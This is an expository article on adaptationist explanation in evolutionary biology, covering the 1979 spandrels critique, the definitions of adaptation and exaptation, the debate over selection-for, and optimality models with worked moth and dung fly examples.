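# Adaptationist explanation in evolutionary biology and the spandrels critique

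## Natural selection, adaptation and the 1979 dispute

An adaptationist explanation accounts for a feature of an organism by identifying the advantage that led natural selection to favour it. An adaptationist might explain polar bears' thick fur, for example, by saying that bears with thicker fur stayed warmer and left more cubs than bears with thinner fur. Biologists have explained features this way since Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the theory of natural selection in 1858, and they have argued for nearly as long about how many features natural selection explains.

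The best-known attack on the overuse of adaptive explanations is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the population geneticist Richard Lewontin, both at Harvard. They objected that their colleagues accepted such explanations because they sounded plausible, and seldom asked whether a feature's form might result from chance, ancestry or the way bodies grow. "Panglossian" refers to Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who finds a good purpose in everything.

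### Natural selection in a small example

In *Adaptation* (1978), an article for *Scientific American*, Lewontin explained that three conditions suffice for evolution by natural selection: individuals of a species differ from one another, offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different kinds of individual leave different numbers of offspring.

One of Lewontin's examples was the peppered moth, which has a pale speckled form and a black one. In the industrial districts of nineteenth-century England, air pollution killed the lichens that normally cover tree trunks. Pale moths stood out on the bare dark bark, birds ate more of them, and by the end of the century the black form had largely replaced the pale one there.

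In a hypothetical example of this process, a sooty wood has 1,000 moths, 100 black and 900 pale. A single gene determines their colour, and it has two variants, or alleles, one for black and one for pale. For simplicity, each moth carries one copy of the gene and passes it on unchanged (real moths carry two). Black moths escape the birds more often and leave an average of 1.2 surviving offspring each, compared with 1.0 for pale moths. The next generation therefore has 120 black moths and 900 pale ones, and the black allele's share has risen from 10 per cent to about 11.8 per cent.

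In general, if *p* is the share of the black allele now, and *a* and *b* are the average numbers of surviving offspring of black and pale moths, the share one generation later is

*p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)*

The ratio of black to pale moths is multiplied by *a/b*, here 1.2, in every generation. Black moths make up half the moths in the wood after about 12 generations and 99 per cent after about 37. Only the ratio of the two averages matters, so if a food shortage halved both, the shares would change in the same way.

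The averages *a* and *b* are the fitnesses of the two kinds of moth. An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring to later generations. A bird may eat a particular black moth on its first day out, but that moth still had the higher fitness. If fitness meant the number of offspring an animal actually left, "the fitter leave more offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, since some individuals always leave more than others by luck. Lewontin avoids this circularity by judging the design first and counting the offspring afterwards. Someone who knew the colour of the bark and the eyesight of birds could have predicted which moths would do better before any had bred.

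This prediction also turns a description of selection into an explanation by advantage. The formula applies to any difference in offspring number, whatever its cause, and includes no term for birds or camouflage. Lewontin makes the same point about his three conditions, which predict that a population will change but not whether its members will fit their surroundings better. Darwin explained this fit with his idea of a struggle for existence, in which some variants help organisms survive competition, predators or drought.

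The claim that the moths are black because black hides them from birds is therefore a claim about the past. It is true only if both forms existed, they passed their colour to their offspring, and birds ate more of the pale ones. If so, the black colour is an adaptation, a trait that spread or persisted because natural selection favoured it for some effect. The moth is an easy case because naturalists could watch the change and could also study moths where the air was clean. The pale form is nearly invisible on the lichen-covered oaks of rural Wales, and it predominates there.

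In most cases, it is harder to show why a trait evolved. Longer leg bones might help a zebra run faster, but that alone doesn't show that selection lengthened zebras' legs to help them escape lions. Lewontin lists ways this explanation could fail. Lions may chiefly take old or injured animals that would soon have died anyway. Longer bones may break more easily or take more energy to grow. If food limits the number of zebras more than lions do, a faster zebra that feeds less efficiently may have no overall advantage.

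### From Darwin to sociobiology

Darwin never held that natural selection was the only cause of evolutionary change. In the 1872 edition of *On the Origin of Species* (available on Darwin Online), he gave an important supporting role to the inherited effects of use and disuse, the idea that parents pass on organs strengthened by exercise or weakened by neglect. He gave a smaller role to the direct action of the environment and to seemingly spontaneous variations, whose importance he admitted he had once underrated. He also complained, with some bitterness, that people kept saying he attributed change to selection alone. He had written in the first edition, prominently at the end of the introduction, that "natural selection has been the main but not the exclusive means of modification".

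In *Darwinism* (1889), Wallace defended what he called Darwin's earlier position, which he thought Darwin had abandoned under unsound criticism, and claimed for his own book the title of "pure Darwinism". He even rejected Darwin's proposal that females shape the ornaments of males by choosing among them. The one large exception he made to natural selection was the human mind. According to the 1899 history *The Science of Life*, he found selection inadequate to explain the higher human qualities and invoked "waves of spiritual influx" to supplement it. The German biologist August Weismann relied on selection as heavily as Wallace did, but for a different reason. He denied that animals can pass on to their offspring anything they acquire during life, and so removed the most important of the causes that Darwin had allowed alongside selection.

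The next disagreement, between Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, two founders of the mathematical theory of evolution, was about how much chance matters. In the moth example, every black moth left exactly the average number of offspring, but real moths vary. In a wood of ten moths, one bird can wipe out even a beneficial allele. Genetic drift is this kind of random change in allele frequencies in a finite population. Fisher held that most natural populations are large enough for such accidents to cancel out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, the central idea of his *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) is that selection is the only important influence on the evolution of traits. In a 1931 paper, Wright pictured species as made up of small, partly separate groups, in which chance could lead a group to combinations of alleles that selection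 alone would not have reached.

Two developments of the 1960s and 1970s went further in these opposite directions. Ecologists began to treat behaviour as a strategy and to calculate which strategy would serve an animal best. W. D. Hamilton did this in 1967 for the proportion of sons and daughters that a mother produces, and others followed with feeding, fighting and mating. In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed in his neutral theory that selection has little or no part in most of the variation in DNA and protein sequences. Biologists immediately began a lasting dispute over Kimura's theory but at first hardly disputed the strategic models.

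That changed after 1975, when the entomologist E. O. Wilson published *Sociobiology*, which extended explanation by selection to social behaviour, including that of humans. Lewontin became one of its most outspoken critics. He objected, as he put it forty years later, that its central concepts were so loose that they could cover anything. He recalled asking Wilson's school how aggression could be part of human nature when some men spend years in prison because they refuse to fight. He expected to be told that refusing was these men's form of aggression.

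### The Royal Society meeting

In December 1978 the Royal Society of London held a meeting on "The Evolution of Adaptation by Natural Selection". The organisers were R. Holliday and John Maynard Smith, who had brought game theory into the study of animal behaviour. *Looking for Spandrels* (2015), a post on the biochemist Larry Moran's blog Sandwalk, lists some of the speakers from the printed proceedings. Maynard Smith gave a paper on game theory, and Richard Dawkins had one with J. R. Krebs on evolutionary arms races.

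The Society had invited Lewontin to put the contrary case. He disliked flying, and Gould went instead. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould recalls that he wrote virtually all of the joint paper. Lewontin agreed in a 2015 interview with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, claiming only the section on the various forces of evolution.

Gould and Lewontin differ somewhat on why the paper came about. Gould connects the invitation to Lewontin's public doubts about sociobiology. Lewontin told Wilson that sociobiology was relevant context, but that they would have written exactly the same paper without it. He added that this was hard to judge in retrospect. The accounts are compatible, since Gould's concerns the invitation and Lewontin's concerns the argument. Gould also had his own reasons. In the early 1970s he had worked on random models of evolutionary trees and seen how much apparent pattern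 chance can produce. For his book *Ontogeny and Phylogeny* (1977), he had then read deeply in the French and German literature on body form, which gave selection a smaller role.

The meeting's programme was more mixed than Gould remembered. He recalled it as strongly adaptationist, with one slot for dissent. But George Williams, whose *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) had set the standard for careful work on adaptation, spoke on why vertebrates produce about as many males as females. He examined two adaptive theories, found the evidence unfavourable to both, and settled for the random shuffling of chromosomes as the explanation.

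Arthur Cain, who studied natural selection in wild populations, summed up the meeting. According to Gould, Cain devoted the whole summary to an attack, accusing Gould and Lewontin of rejecting something they knew to be true because they disliked its politics. Gould replied with the Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, which he traced to a line of Horace about owing allegiance to no master. The proceedings omit the general discussion, so there is no printed record of this exchange. They do include Cain's summary, and the passage quoted on Sandwalk fits Gould's memory of its tone. In it, Cain wrote of people with an "a priori and dogmatic dislike" of natural selection, gave George Bernard Shaw as an example, and wondered whether natural selection might itself explain why people resist the idea.

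### The argument of the paper

Gould and Lewontin open with the spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice. These spaces exist because of how arches meet, however well the mosaics now fill them. Gould and Lewontin then describe a two-step way of working that they call the adaptationist programme.

An adaptationist first divides the organism into traits, then explains each one as a structure that selection has designed as well as possible for its function. Gould and Lewontin object that the division may not match anything in the animal. Their favourite example is the human chin. In a 1978 article, Lewontin explains why attempts to show why selection enlarged it had failed to convince. The lower jaw has two regions of growth, one for the bone and one for the tooth sockets. Both shrank in human evolution, but the tooth-bearing region shrank faster, leaving the chin sticking out. Selection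 may well help explain why the two regions shrank at different rates, but that explanation would concern jaws and teeth rather than the chin itself.

In the second step, when some part turns out to be less than ideal, the biologist says that an organism cannot improve every part at once, because each improvement makes something else worse, and that the animal as a whole is the best compromise. Lewontin had described such a case. For birds that carry food back to a nest, Gordon Orians calculated which size of prey would bring in the most energy for the effort. The birds tended towards that size but did not fully reach it. Orians explained the gap as a compromise with the need to return quickly to unguarded young.

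He may have been right, and trade-offs certainly exist. But Gould and Lewontin object that the second step still allows only explanations based on selection. Selection explains a good fit, and selection on something else explains a poor one, so no one considers whether the poor fit has another kind of cause. Gould and Lewontin then accuse their colleagues of accepting any plausible story that agrees with natural selection.

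Gould and Lewontin expected critics to call their account of adaptationism a caricature, since every biologist admits that some traits are not adaptive. They answered that biologists admit the alternatives in principle but confine them to conditions so rare that they never have to use them. The stock example was genetic drift, which textbooks described as important only in populations so small that they would probably die out soon anyway. Gould and Lewontin quote George Romanes, a younger associate of Darwin's, who had similarly complained in the nineteenth century that Wallace never recognised any cause other than natural selection, even though he never said that other causes were impossible.

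This makes the charge one about habits, which are hard to prove. Testing it properly would require counting how often biologists who failed with one adaptive hypothesis went on to try a non-adaptive one. Gould and Lewontin instead give examples, ranging from research papers to the sign beside a fibreglass *Tyrannosaurus* in Boston's Museum of Science. These show that the habit existed, but not how common it was. Some of the people criticised evidently recognised the habit in themselves. Joe Felsenstein, an evolutionary geneticist who had studied under Lewontin, remarked in a comment on the blog Sandwalk that he knew one of them, and that this person became much less free with imagined adaptive scenarios afterwards.

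As a remedy Gould and Lewontin propose a return to Darwin's pluralism, the view that constraint, chance and history matter alongside selection in explaining traits. They list five alternatives to the idea that selection built a trait directly for its present use:

1. Neither selection nor adaptation: alleles spread or disappear through genetic drift.
2. No selection on the part in question: it changes because growth or shared genes tie it to another part that selection is changing.
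3. Selection and adaptation come apart: an allele can spread without improving the fit to the environment, and an organism can come to fit its environment by growing to suit it.
4. Selection and adaptation, with several equally good solutions: history decides which one a population reaches.
5. A later use for an existing part: architecture, development or history put the part there, and the use came afterwards.

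Gould and Lewontin's appeal to Darwin is looser than it sounds, because they take from him mostly a readiness to consider more than one kind of cause. Geneticists have since rejected the inherited effects of use and disuse, the cause Darwin ranked next to selection, and Gould and Lewontin concede that not all of his supporting mechanisms survive. Two of those mechanisms do have later versions on the list: Darwin's "correlation of growth" in the second entry and the direct action of the environment in the third. The mathematics of drift in the first entry comes from twentieth-century population genetics.

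### What Gould and Lewontin did not deny

Gould and Lewontin accepted natural selection, although many readers have taken the paper for an attack on it. They state that Darwin regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution and add "as do we". Gould later said that he knew of no way to build well-adapted structures except by natural selection. Lewontin had written in 1978 that "adaptation is a real phenomenon". He thought it no accident that so many unrelated animals had solved the problem of swimming in much the same way, with fins in fish, flippers in whales, paddles in penguins and flattened bodies in sea snakes.

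In that article he defended the programme he would soon criticise. He argued that if biologists could explain the easy cases by adaptation and attribute every difficult one to drift or correlated growth, their theory could not be tested. They were in a sense forced to look for adaptation everywhere, because the alternatives, though surely at work in many cases, could not be tested in any particular one. A year later he and Gould were more hopeful about testing the alternatives. They suggested, for instance, that the tiny forelimbs of *Tyrannosaurus* might be a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs, and said that biologists could check this with standard measurements of body proportions.

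Even unfriendly critics accept that the paper did not reject natural selection. Dawkins (2018), in *Foxes in the Show*, calls it overrated but says that philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, misunderstood it when they read it as a critique of the very idea of adaptation. The paper's tone is partly to blame for this misreading. Queller (1995), who thought that other biologists had already answered its arguments, described it as "an opinion piece, a polemic, a manifesto, and a rhetorical masterpiece". Gould's manner cannot have helped. A biologist quoted in Sandwalk (2009), who had Gould on his thesis committee, remembered that getting him to grant selection even relative importance was like pulling teeth, and that Lewontin was much less extreme.

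The paper also defends a positive thesis that goes well beyond urging caution. Gould and Lewontin distinguish two versions of a continental European tradition that gave body plans priority over adaptation. They reject the strong version, in which some unknown internal mechanism produces the major steps of evolution, as close to mysticism. The version they favour allows that selection may cause every change, but holds that ancestry, development and the geometry of bodies restrict the possible changes so severely that these restrictions become the most interesting part of evolution. A biologist can agree that selection is not the only cause of evolution, as nearly all did in 1979, and still reject this claim about restrictions.

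## Adaptation, function and present usefulness

One of Gould and Lewontin's complaints in 1979 was that biologists mistook a trait's current use for the reason it arose. The word "adaptation" makes this mistake easy because some biologists use it for a trait with a certain history, and others for a trait that is useful today.

### Two definitions of adaptation

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, gives an exact form of the historical definition. A trait is an adaptation for doing X if it evolved in a population's ancestors because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because having it caused X. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths give the example of the eye-blink reflex, which is an adaptation for protecting the eye because it exists as a result of protecting the eyes of ancestral animals. An adaptation in this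 sense need not still be useful. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the example of the human appendix, which once housed bacteria that broke down cellulose, though people no longer need to digest cellulose.

In 1993 the biologists Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman proposed a definition of adaptation that makes no reference to a trait's history. Reeve and Sherman (2001), in *Adaptations*, define an adaptation as the variant with the highest reproductive success among a well-specified set of variants in a given environment. To apply the definition, a biologist lists the variants, fixes the environment and compares how many offspring each variant leaves. The result depends on which variants are listed. Black may be the best colour for a moth in a sooty wood if the only alternative is pale, but a moth that could change colour to match the bark might leave more offspring than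 either.

The two definitions give different results for the moths once conditions change. Suppose that the air clears, the lichens return, and black moths now leave 0.8 surviving offspring for every 1.0 that pale moths leave. On Reeve and Sherman's definition, the pale colour is now the adaptation and the black colour is not. On the historical definition, the remaining black moths still carry an adaptation for hiding on sooty bark, even though it now makes them more likely to be eaten. The definitions also differ on the very first black moth in a sooty wood. Its colour arose by chance and is already the best available, but selection has not yet had any effect on it, so it is an adaptation on Reeve and Sherman's definition but not on the historical one.

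Both definitions are valid. The historical one is suited to asking why a trait exists, and the other to asking what selection would favour now, which is usually easier to measure. It is a mistake to treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

Darwin avoided this mistake in a case that Gould and a fellow palaeontologist, Elisabeth Vrba, later revived. A newborn mammal's skull bones are still separated by gaps, called sutures, which help the head through the birth canal. Darwin agreed that the sutures may be indispensable for birth. But young birds and reptiles have them too, and they only have to get out of a broken egg. He concluded that the sutures arose from the laws of growth and that mammals later took advantage of them. In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) point out that George Williams, by his strict usage of 1966, would agree with Darwin, while the zoologist Walter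 Bock would have called the sutures an adaptation, because he counted any feature that helps an individual survive and reproduce in its environment.

A trait's origin and its persistence can need separate explanations. If mammals whose skulls fused too early tended to die at birth, then selection has kept the sutures open, and birth is part of the reason mammals still have them. But birth would not explain why vertebrates had sutures in the first place.

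### Function and exaptation

"Function" has the same ambiguity. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but few people would say that hearts are for making it. On what philosophers call the selected-effect account, the function of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured it. Hearts exist because pumping blood kept ancestral animals alive, and the noise contributed nothing. The account also explains why a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Its function depends on what hearts did in the past. The drawbacks are that nobody can establish a function just by watching what a part does today, and that a new mutation has no function in its first generation, however helpful it is.

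Williams used "function" for the operation of an adaptation and "effect" for a consequence that selection had not shaped the trait to produce. This left no name for a trait that is useful only through such an effect. Gould and Vrba later called such a trait an exaptation, meaning a feature that is useful now but that selection shaped for a different use or did not shape for any use.

Gould and Vrba's best-known example is feathers, for which they described a common scenario without endorsing it. In this scenario, feathers first spread because they kept small dinosaurs warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped these animals catch insects, as the palaeontologist John Ostrom had proposed. The feathered arms later proved useful for flight, and selection modified the feathers, skeleton, nerves and muscles for flying. The black heron of Africa now also uses its wings for shade, spreading them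 like an umbrella over shallow water while it hunts for fish beneath them. Its wings seem no different from those of close relatives that don't fish this way, so there is no sign that selection has reshaped them for shading.

The scenario answers an old objection to Darwin. In 1871 the zoologist St George Mivart asked how the first stages of a useful structure could have been of any use. Later writers asked what good 5 per cent of a wing would be. The usual reply is that the early stages did some other job. Textbooks called such structures "preadaptations" and then had to explain that no foresight was involved. Gould and Vrba wanted to replace this term, but they said they wouldn't have written the paper if every exaptation had begun as an adaptation for something else. They were more interested in features that began as by-products, such as the spandrels of the 1979 paper, and suspected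 that most of evolution's flexibility came from these. Feathers, their clearest case, don't support that suspicion, because on the usual account selection favoured them from the start.

Gould and Vrba also said that finding a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle the question about flight. Palaeontologists have since found feathered dinosaurs, and according to Live Science's *Exaptation*, the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly. This rules out flight as the reason feathers first spread, but it doesn't show that the reason was warmth.

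Proteins can provide clearer cases because biochemists can compare their sequences. Gould and Vrba used lysozyme as an example, an enzyme in mucus and egg white that kills bacteria by dissolving their cell walls. Its sequence is so similar to that of alpha-lactalbumin, a protein that helps the mammary glands make milk sugar, that the two must share an ancestor. A spare copy of the lysozyme gene apparently changed and acquired the new function. Because selection altered the copy, the milk protein is itself an adaptation for making milk.

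A protein in the lens of the eye can gain a new use without a separate, altered copy of its gene. Lens cells contain large amounts of crystallins, transparent proteins that bend light. In ducks, one crystallin is lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that other tissues use in energy metabolism, and the same gene encodes it in both roles. The enzyme is much older than the duck lens, so its optical use cannot explain why it exists, though that use may well explain why the duck's lens cells make so much of it.

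Some biologists think the term "exaptation" is unnecessary. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, uses penguins to argue this. The earliest known fossil penguins already swam and could not fly, and later penguins had wings more thoroughly modified for swimming. On this view, penguin wings are adaptations that selection made out of older structures. Gould and Vrba had allowed for such changes, which they called secondary adaptations, and they expected most complex features to be mixtures of exaptations and adaptations. In their terms, having a wing at all is an exaptation for swimming, while the wing's modified shape is an adaptation for it. The critics are therefore right that "is the penguin's wing an exaptation?" is a poor question, because the answer depends on which feature of the wing is meant.

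### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The historical definition relies on the phrase "selection for". If animals with hearts outbreed animals without them, pumping and thumping both become more common in the population. In Sober's terms, there is selection of both traits, because both increase, but selection for pumping only. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully.

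Sober explains the difference with a toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. Several disks with holes in them divide the inside, with large holes in the top disk and smaller ones further down. Someone gathers all the balls at the top and shakes the toy. The red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones stop in the middle, and the green ones reach the bottom. If reaching the bottom counts as success, there was selection of green balls, but they got there because they were small, and a large green ball would have stayed at the top.

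Biologists have long known that one gene can affect two traits, and that a useless or harmful gene can spread because it sits close to a useful one on a chromosome. Even the moths may be such a case. In a 2010 article for The New York Review of Books, Lewontin noted that the caterpillars of the dark-winged form also survive slightly better. The black moths' advantage of 1.2 to 1.0 in the sooty wood could combine a factor of 1.05 from hardier caterpillars with a factor of about 1.14 from adults that birds overlook. The formula for the spread of the black allele uses only the product, so the same rise in black moths could result from bird predation alone, caterpillar survival alone or any mixture of the two. To separate the two effects, a biologist has to count survivors at each stage of life or raise the moths where there are no birds.

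### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini think that the theory of natural selection cannot account for this distinction. Both are atheists and accept that species evolved from common ancestors. Their argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) concerns traits that always occur together in a population, as pumping and thumping do. In Sober's reconstruction it has four premises:

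1. If there is selection for pumping but not for thumping, then something must be true about what would happen if the two came apart. For instance, silent hearts that pumped would spread, and noisy hearts that didn't pump would not.
2. That can be true only if natural selection has a mind, and so can aim at one trait rather than the other, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
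3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.

So there is never selection for one of two such traits without selection for the other. If so, a trait is never an adaptation for one effect but not for another that always accompanies it.

Sober agrees that selection is mindless and that claims about selection imply something about what would happen if the traits did not occur together. But he disagrees with Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini about whether there are laws of evolution. They deny that there are any, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the rest of the animal and on its surroundings. Sober replies that the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, and there is still a law of gravity. In answers to critics written for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that the law of gravity involves only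 masses and distances, whereas a law of evolution would have to cover every kind of creature and every kind of environment separately.

Sober's own example, a simple case of Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio, does not fit that description. Suppose that some parents produce only sons and others only daughters, that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and that mating is random. If a generation of 60 males and 40 females has 120 offspring, each with one father and one mother, the males average two offspring and the females three. A parent of daughters can therefore expect more grandchildren than a parent of the same number of sons. Whenever males are in excess in such a population, there is selection for producing daughters, and the model is not specific to any species or habitat. Sober thinks that models like this are true by mathematics alone, so some philosophers would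 refuse to call them laws. The argument fails whether or not mathematical truths count as laws, because either there are laws about selection for traits or something other than a law can support claims about what would happen if one of two traits occurred without the other.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini complain that most reviewers misread them. They agree that the heart's pumping, not its thumping, helps animals survive, and that scientists can find this out. Similarly, anyone who gets tipsy on Scotch with ice can learn which ingredient is responsible by trying each alone. But natural selection can't run experiments. They say it can only respond to correlations between traits and fitness, and two traits that always occur together have the same correlation with fitness. They want to know by what mechanism selection favours the trait that helps survival over the one that merely accompanies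 it.

Sober answers that such a mechanism would have nothing to do. Selection for pumping just means that pumping causes animals to reproduce more. He had already argued in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) that denying there is ever selection for a trait means denying that having a trait ever causes better survival, even when the trait is resistance to DDT and the animal is an insect in a sprayed field. The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher similarly reply that dark colour helps a moth to survive and reproduce, and that no further mechanism has to distinguish the colour from whatever accompanies it.

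Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that this makes the theory empty. If "selected for" means "causes reproductive success", then saying that a trait was selected for because it causes reproductive success is like saying that John is unmarried because he is a bachelor. They are right about that sentence, but biologists are usually explaining why the trait became common. "Black moths became common because their colour hid them from birds" is not true by definition, since the moths might have become common through luck or because their caterpillars were hardier.

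The remaining disagreement is smaller. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini grant that polar bears are white partly because white bears had more success in the snow, but they call this natural history, a collection of separate stories with no theory behind them. Sober points to a middle ground, the general models that biologists have of sex ratios, foraging and cooperation. *What Darwin Got Wrong* never discusses such models of selection in detail. Block and Kitcher similarly complained that the book shows "no detailed engagement with the practice of evolutionary biology" (quoted in Cognition and Culture, 2010, *Block and Kitcher review What Darwin Got Wrong by Fodor and Piatelli-Palmarini*).

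One of the book's examples, a frog that snaps at flies and at any other small dark thing that moves, is harder to dismiss. In a pond where all such things are flies, snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things are the same behaviour. The frog's eye responds to small dark things, and responding to them feeds the frog because they are flies. These causes are clear enough, but philosophers disagree about whether this history settles what the frog is trying to catch. A similar doubt arises about an AI system if two different motives would have served it equally well in training.

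### Selection without good fit, and good fit without selection

Gould and Lewontin separated selection from adaptation in another way. They used "adaptation" here to mean an organism's good fit to its environment, whatever produced that fit.

Lewontin described a hypothetical case of selection without any improvement in fit, in which a mutation doubles the number of eggs an animal lays in a species whose numbers are limited by a fixed supply of food. Suppose that a pond can feed 1,000 adults, that a normal animal lays 100 eggs and a mutant 200, and that every egg has the same chance of surviving. Suppose also that offspring lay as many eggs as their parents did. If the pond starts with 10 mutants, they lay 2,000 eggs and the other 990 animals lay 99,000. About 20 of the 1,000 survivors are mutants. The ratio of mutants to normal animals doubles every generation, so mutants are the majority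 after seven generations and more than 99 per cent of the population after fourteen.

By then the pond still holds 1,000 adults, each leaving one surviving offspring on average, as before. The only difference is that one egg in 200 now survives instead of one in 100. If a predator starts eating the extra young, the population may even shrink while selection still favours the animals that lay more eggs. Sober makes the more general point that fitter variants replace less fit ones, but the average number of offspring usually can't keep rising because resources run out.

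The example is less damaging to adaptationists than it may look. Laying 200 eggs is an adaptation on the historical definition, because it spread by giving its bearers more offspring than their neighbours, and it is also one on Reeve and Sherman's definition. The example refutes only the assumption that a trait favoured by selection must make animals better suited to their surroundings or benefit the population.

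Gould and Lewontin used corals and sponges as examples of good fit without selection. Many have shapes well suited to the currents they live in, but the current itself largely produces these shapes as they grow. Genetically identical members of one colony can grow into different shapes in different spots, so selection among genes can't explain the difference between them. Similarly, some aquatic insects grow into smaller adults if the water is warmer or colder than their optimum. Their body sizes would vary with the climate and look like the result of local selection, even if the insects were genetically the same everywhere.

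Selection may still explain why corals can respond to currents. Gould and Lewontin concede that the capacity for such adjustments is presumably heritable, though the adjustments are not. A biologist who finds a coral whose shape suits the local current therefore has to ask whether selection favoured that shape over others or favoured a way of growing that produces many shapes. Moving pieces of one colony to different currents would help distinguish these possibilities.

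### From present use to origin

If biologists alter a trait and the animals then leave fewer offspring, the trait contributes to reproduction now. Sober suggests testing hearts this way, at least in principle, by stopping the pumping while leaving the noise, or muffling the noise while leaving the pumping. Geneticists can separate the effects of two linked genes by disabling each in turn, and then both. If the trait also varies and offspring inherit the differences, selection is acting on it today and may be the reason it persists. To conclude that selection also favored the trait in the past, a biologist needs evidence that it had the same effect when it first spread.

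The spotted hyena shows how badly biologists can err without that evidence. The female has a clitoris as large as a male's penis, and fused labia that look like a scrotum. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, observed that hyenas returning to their clan sniff and lick one another's genitals in greeting. He wrote that it was "impossible to think of any other purpose" for the female's organs, and suggested that they might have evolved because of this use.

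Gould and Vrba proposed another explanation. Female spotted hyenas are larger than males and dominate them. If high levels of male hormones cause this, the same hormones could also enlarge the genitals as a side effect, and the greeting could have come later. Measurements published in 1979 fitted this idea. Male and female spotted hyenas had similar levels of these hormones, but females had much lower levels than males in two other hyena species, where females are not dominant and have ordinary genitals. Gould and Vrba admitted that the causation could also be reversed. Selection could have favoured prominent genitals for the greeting and raised hormone levels to produce them, with size and dominance as side effects. The greeting is equally useful today under either explanation.

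The order of events can sometimes show whether a trait arose for its present use. Skull sutures are older than live birth in mammals and feathers are older than flight, so neither can have arisen for its later use. But a trait that appeared only after its use became possible may have evolved for that use, or may have come along with something else that changed at the same time. Lauder, Leroi and Rose (1993), in *Adaptations and History*, warn that genetic links between traits, performance and fitness can be so complex that comparisons between species are a poor guide to past selection, especially if the trait arose only once. The fins and flippers of Lewontin's swimming animals arose many times. But among the hyenas that Gould and Vrba compared, only the spotted hyena has females with unusual genitals, high androgen levels and dominance over males, so all three traits may date from a single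 episode, and the comparison can't show which of them selection favoured.

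## Optimality models: how selection is used to predict traits

In the best adaptationist work, a biologist first calculates what an animal would do if selection had favoured the most successful of its options, and then measures what the animal does. The calculation often gives a number, such as a length of time or a proportion of sons, so the explanation can be wrong by a definite amount. By contrast, Hans Kruuk's explanation of the female hyena's genitals by the greeting ceremony predicted nothing that he hadn't already seen. Accurate numerical predictions make the strongest case for explaining traits by selection, because chance or ancestry alone would give no reason to expect those numbers.

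### The parts of a model

An optimality model predicts that an animal will have the best trait available to it. To build one, a biologist specifies the animal's options, the limits imposed by its time, energy or body, and the quantity that the best option maximises. Alan Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, calls this quantity the "maximand". In symbols, the biologist looks for the option *x*, in a set *X* of feasible options, that maximises the maximand *f(x)*. In Gordon Orians's study of birds carrying food to their nests, the options were prey of different sizes, the limits came from the effort each size required, and the maximand was the energy brought home for that effort.

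Grafen's title refers to the analogy behind this procedure. The biologist asks what a rational animal would choose if it wanted to maximise its fitness, though real animals need not reason this way. As the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *Fitness maximization*, the procedure assumes that selection tends to leave populations in a state where animals behave as if they had chosen the best of their feasible options.

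The quantity maximized in an optimality model is usually a proxy for fitness, such as energy per hour, which is much easier to measure than number of descendants. A proxy can leave out something that matters. For example, Orians thought energy was an incomplete measure for birds that also had to guard their young.

### How long a dung fly should copulate

Female yellow dung flies come to fresh cattle dung to lay eggs, and males come there to find females. Geoff Parker used these flies for one of the first quantitative tests of an optimality model, and *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reviews the results. A female usually arrives carrying sperm from earlier matings, but the last male to mate with her fertilises about 80 per cent of her eggs on average, because his sperm displace the sperm already there. Early experimenters interrupted matings after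 different lengths of time and found that the male's share of the eggs rises with mating time, but more and more slowly. After mating, the male guards the female until she has finished laying. Mating and guarding both take time that he could spend looking for another female.

Let *t* be the number of minutes a male copulates, *g(t)* the share of the female's eggs that he fertilises as a result, and *T* the average time he spends finding each female and guarding her. Over many matings he fertilises

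*R(t) = g(t) / (T + t)*

clutches of eggs per minute. This rate is highest where its slope is zero. The slope is

*[g′(t)(T + t) − g(t)] / (T + t)²*

so the best copulation time, *t\**, satisfies

*g′(t\*) = g(t\*) / (T + t\*)*

The left side is the rate at which the male's share is rising when he stops. The right side is his average rate of success over the whole cycle of searching, mating and guarding. He should stop when another minute with this female would gain him no more than an average minute of the cycle does. Ecologists call this result the marginal value theorem, and they also use it to predict when an animal should leave a patch of food.

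To illustrate the calculation with invented figures of roughly the right size, suppose that in each minute of copulation the male secures about 6 per cent of the eggs he has not yet secured, so that his share after *t* minutes is *g(t) = 1 − e^(−0.06t)*. Suppose also that finding and guarding a female take 150 minutes.

| Minutes of copulation | Share of eggs fertilised | Clutches fertilised per hour |
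|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 0.247 |
| 36 | 88% | 0.285 |
| 42 | 92% | 0.287 |
| 80 | 99% | 0.259 |

The best time is about 42 minutes. If females became scarcer and *T* doubled to 300 minutes, the best time would rise to about 52 minutes, because a male who left early would then wait longer for his next chance.

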